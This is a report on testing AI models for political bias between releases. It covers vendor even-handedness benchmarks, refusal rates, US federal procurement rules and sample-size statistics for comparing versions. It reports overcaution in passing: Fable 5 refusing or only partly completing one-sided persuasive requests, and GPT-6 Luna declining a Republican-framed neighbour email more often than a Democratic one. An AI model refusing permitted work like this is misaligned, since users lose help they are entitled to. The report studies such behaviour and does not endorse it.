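None of these comparisons shows what the developers intended. Timoneda makes this point about the change in abortion answers between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. xAI may have wanted the change, or it may have been a side effect of training decisions made for other reasons, and the answers would look the same in both cases.

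## Does each release need its own assessment?

A release's name and number don't show whether its political answers have changed, so the only way to find out is to test it. Many tests would find the same leaning, only slightly stronger or weaker, so whether every release is worth testing depends on what the model is for.

### The case against testing every time

A buyer who only wants to know whether a model leans left on American questionnaires can usually guess without a new assessment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both left-libertarian, and so were nearly all of the later models researchers tested. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A company that checks 20 topics separately, each at the 5% significance level, should expect about one false positive per release if nothing has changed.

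The computing cost of a test is too low to be a strong objection to assessing each release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a test with 2,700 answers of 600 tokens each would cost about $65. Even if long reasoning and a judge model raised the cost tenfold, it would be about $650.

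The main expense is people's time, because someone has to write questions that suit the product, check the judge model's decisions and repeat the work in other languages. Having members of the public rate the answers costs far more.

The releases also come quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 by 28 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A full study of one model could easily take longer than the gap before the next.

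### The case for it

Most releases may change little, but nobody knows in advance which ones will change a lot. On Anthropic's paired requests, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5, while Grok 4.3 scored far below Grok 4, though different grading may explain part of the drop. An operator who skipped testing the Grok upgrade because the GPT upgrade had changed little would have missed that drop.

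A stable overall leaning is also little reassurance to someone whose product deals with a single issue. GPT-5.4 and its Mini version had similar average scores on American survey questions but differed greatly on abortion.

These arguments support a short, cheap test for every release, with a longer one when the short test finds a change or when the use is sensitive. Operators who rely on a chat product also need to repeat the test on a schedule, because the company can change the product without announcing it.

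### Where a small shift matters

Elections are the clearest case, partly because political use is concentrated in time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, the broader political share was about 10% and the election share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Election conversations were therefore about ten times as common as a few weeks earlier, and a model updated in late October would have received most of its election questions soon after the update.

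Requests about whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the October analysis. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in these contests often have little other information, so a slight change in which arguments the model mentions could matter more there than in a Senate race.

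A small shift can also matter at scale. If a chatbot answers 100,000 election questions in a day, a rise in one-sided answers from 50% to 60% adds 10,000 one-sided answers. And if researchers are using a model to label news articles or speeches and it changes halfway through, their data may show a political trend that never happened.

A shift of the same size hardly matters for a tool that writes software or summarises invoices, so the operator could reasonably skip the test.

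### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic has reported on the political bias of each new model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It first tested the models by hand and later automated the test. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the automated version, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about evidence.

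Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views and refusals.

| Model (November 2025) | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
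| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect the result. The test uses mainly American topics and gives every topic equal weight. It ends after one answer, so it would not detect a model that starts out balanced but loses that balance after several messages.

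The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But the judges' 8% disagreement is larger than most of the gaps at the top of the table, so scores from different judges are a poor basis for comparing releases.

### Successive Claude models

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. The next table shows results on Anthropic's measure through 2026.

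| Model | Published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Fable 5, with system prompt | 2026 | Comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5, with system prompt | 2026 | Within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5, no system prompt | September 2026 | 94.9% |
| Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Slightly above Opus 5 |
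| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

The April figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, a news summary of a post by the company. The comparison with Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

The even-handedness score hardly changed, while the other measures moved more. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model gave opposing views 70% of the time but refused more often than other recent models. Most of these refusals were partial, such as a short outline followed by counterarguments instead of a persuasive essay. Refusals usually affected both sides of a pair, and those that affected only one side were roughly balanced between left and right. A customer who needed help with one-sided speeches would have noticed the additional refusals.

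Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests, fewer than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and gave opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already changed how the test grades answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the scores of older models. It did not rerun Fable 5 and left it out of the comparison. Fable 5's score in one card and Sonnet 5's in the next therefore come from different versions of the test.

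The best measurement of a change between releases is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement was mainly on requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of a position.

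Failures fell from about 69 of the 1,350 pairs to 23, a drop of 3.4 percentage points. Each topic appears in nine pairs, so the pairs may not be independent. If they were all independent, the drop would be almost five times its standard error, far more than chance would produce. If a model treated all nine pairs on a topic alike, the test would contain only 150 independent observations, and the drop would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. The true figure is probably in between, and a topic-by-topic comparison would settle it.

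With Claude.ai's system prompt, the same upgrade made little difference, and Fable 5.1 was about as even-handed as Fable 5 and Opus 5. A business that uses the model through the API with its own instructions could therefore see a change that chatbot users don't. Anthropic reported results with and without the system prompt for Fable 5.1, whereas Fable 5's card gave results only with it.

The 99% figure comes from an October post by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated website The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no details of how many pairs or which judge Anthropic's run used. It wrote 36 pairs of its own, and two judge models from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them for both Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. These results are consistent with 99%, but their uncertainty intervals reach down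 to 82%, so a test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish a model at 99% from one at 90%.

Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room to show further improvement. Anthropic both trains and tests its models for even-handedness, so a high score shows that the training achieved what the company measures. Other kinds of slant could still change between releases.

### How Opus 4.1 can score both 95% and 44.4%

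Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on Anthropic's measure and 44.4% on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark of paired topics. Both figures can be right because the tests use different questions and standards.

Anthropic's pairs take opposite sides of one question, such as whether a health law works, while the Center's pairs match different subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Some of the Center's requests also urge the model not to hold back. A model may help with both sides of a policy argument and still be gentler with one religion or politician than with another.

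The standards differ most over caveats. Suppose a model writes two full essays on rent limits, one for and one against, and adds "critics disagree" to only one of them. The pair can pass Anthropic's main measure, which covers depth and quality, because opposing views are scored separately. The Center's judge checks for this kind of difference and would mark the pair down. Opus 4.1 scored only 29.8% on that part of the benchmark, which pulled down its average.

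The Center ran both tests on other companies' models too, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored more than 30 points higher on Anthropic's requests than on the Center's. These large gaps make it less likely that Claude does well on Anthropic's test because a Claude model grades it.

The Center's pairs may not be true opposites. Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama had different records, so a fair critic need not treat them identically. These differences are a reason not to expect 100%, but they don't explain changes between releases, since every model gets the same pairs. Anthropic's test would be more useful to a campaign that wants speeches for either side, and the Center's to a school that wants fair portraits of politicians.

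### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI tests its models with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays, and the charged conservative version describes an invasion and calls for the military. A model may adjust its tone to the user, but its facts and its coverage of the arguments should stay the same.

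A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering one side when several deserve attention
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. A 30% fall from those scores is only 0.03 or 0.04 on the scale. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as good examples did not score zero. GPT-5 also graded its own answers as well as its predecessors', so outside grading would be a useful check.

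The models showed most of their bias on charged questions, and liberal ones moved them more than conservative ones. A short release test that used only neutral questions would miss this. OpenAI also applied its method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion, and because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, the percentage is a poor measure of bias in the political ones.

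OpenAI's result for GPT-5 doesn't carry over to its successors. GPT-5.2, for example, did much worse than GPT-5 on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark. The evidence for GPT-6 Luna is more limited. The Stochastic Parrot tested Republican and Democratic versions of a request for an email to a neighbour, 10 times each. Luna declined the Republican version 7 times and the Democratic version once. If Luna were equally likely to decline either version, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time, but this result comes from a single pair of requests.

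### What the US government requires

American federal agencies have had rules on this since December 2025, under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to indicate any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

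In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The rules do not bind national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the Office decides otherwise.

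Every vendor of a language model must supply four things:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card
3. guidance for users, such as tutorials
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for it, an agency may ask for more information, including details of system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the methods and results of bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

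Updating a model does not automatically trigger a new check. A footnote says only that agencies should "consider requiring" new disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements, features or components to a model under contract. At the pace of Anthropic's autumn releases, a model could change several times during a one-year contract while the agency relied on a single set of documents.

The rules also exempt models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still examine them before use. This makes some sense, since a free download has no vendor to fill in the forms, and the agency can keep the file unchanged. But the agency may also train the model further, which can shift its answers in ways that examining the original would not detect. The exemption does not cover models inside other software that agencies buy, so they must still request information about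 those.

A vendor can satisfy the memorandum's minimum list without running any political test, which seems the most serious gap. Leaving the decision about testing to agencies does avoid pointless tests, because they buy models for very different purposes. Vought notes that neutrality will probably matter less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that public-facing models may need more documentation. But this approach only works if the agency knows which tests to ask for.

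The order emphasizes intention, but a company could shift its model's stance by accident, and outsiders can't tell whether a shift was deliberate. The reporting channel helps because users can complain about an answer whatever its cause. But it is a poor way to notice a gradual shift, since each user sees only their own conversations.

### A procedure for comparing two releases

Suppose a state election office runs a chatbot that explains ballot measures, and its supplier offers a new version of the model. The office could check whether the new version gives one-sided answers more often by taking the following steps.

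1. **Fix the versions.** Use the dated name of each model and the same system prompt, search setting and reasoning setting. Test both in the same week, before the supplier withdraws the old one.
2. **Reuse the prompts.** Put exactly the same questions to both models, and choose in advance the one result that will decide the matter. Keep some questions unpublished, so that no developer can train on them.
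3. **Vary the wording and language.** Ask in several wordings, some of them charged, and in each language that the office serves. Include users who reveal their politics as well as anonymous ones.
4. **Record refusals separately.** Count left-only, right-only, two-sided and refused answers. A single average could hide a move from one kind to another.
5. **Use one judge for everything.** Mix the answers, remove the models' names and have people check a sample of the decisions.
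6. **Measure the noise.** Run the old version twice, with the questions in a different order, and see how much its results differ from each other.

The number of questions depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of one-sided answers from the old and new versions. For a test at the 5% significance level that finds a real change 80% of the time, each version needs

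$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent answers. For a move from 50% to 60%, this is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

If the office then found exactly 50% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 3 to 17 points. The office could be confident that one-sided answers had become more common, but not of the size of the increase. Detecting an increase from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 answers per version.

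Repeating a question doesn't add a full independent answer, because answers to one question tend to resemble each other. If the office asks 50 questions eight times each, it has 400 answers per version, which looks like enough. With *m* repeats and a correlation *ρ* between answers to the same question, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{400}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{400}{1 + 7 \times 0.5} \approx 89$$

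for a correlation of 0.5. With 89 independent answers per version, the test could reliably detect only a change of about 21 points.

Comparing the two versions question by question recovers some of this loss, because differences between easy and contentious questions cancel out. If 20% of the questions change from a two-sided to a one-sided answer and 10% change the other way, the net increase is again 10 points, but about 230 different questions would be enough. An office with a limited budget should therefore write more questions before paying for more repeats.
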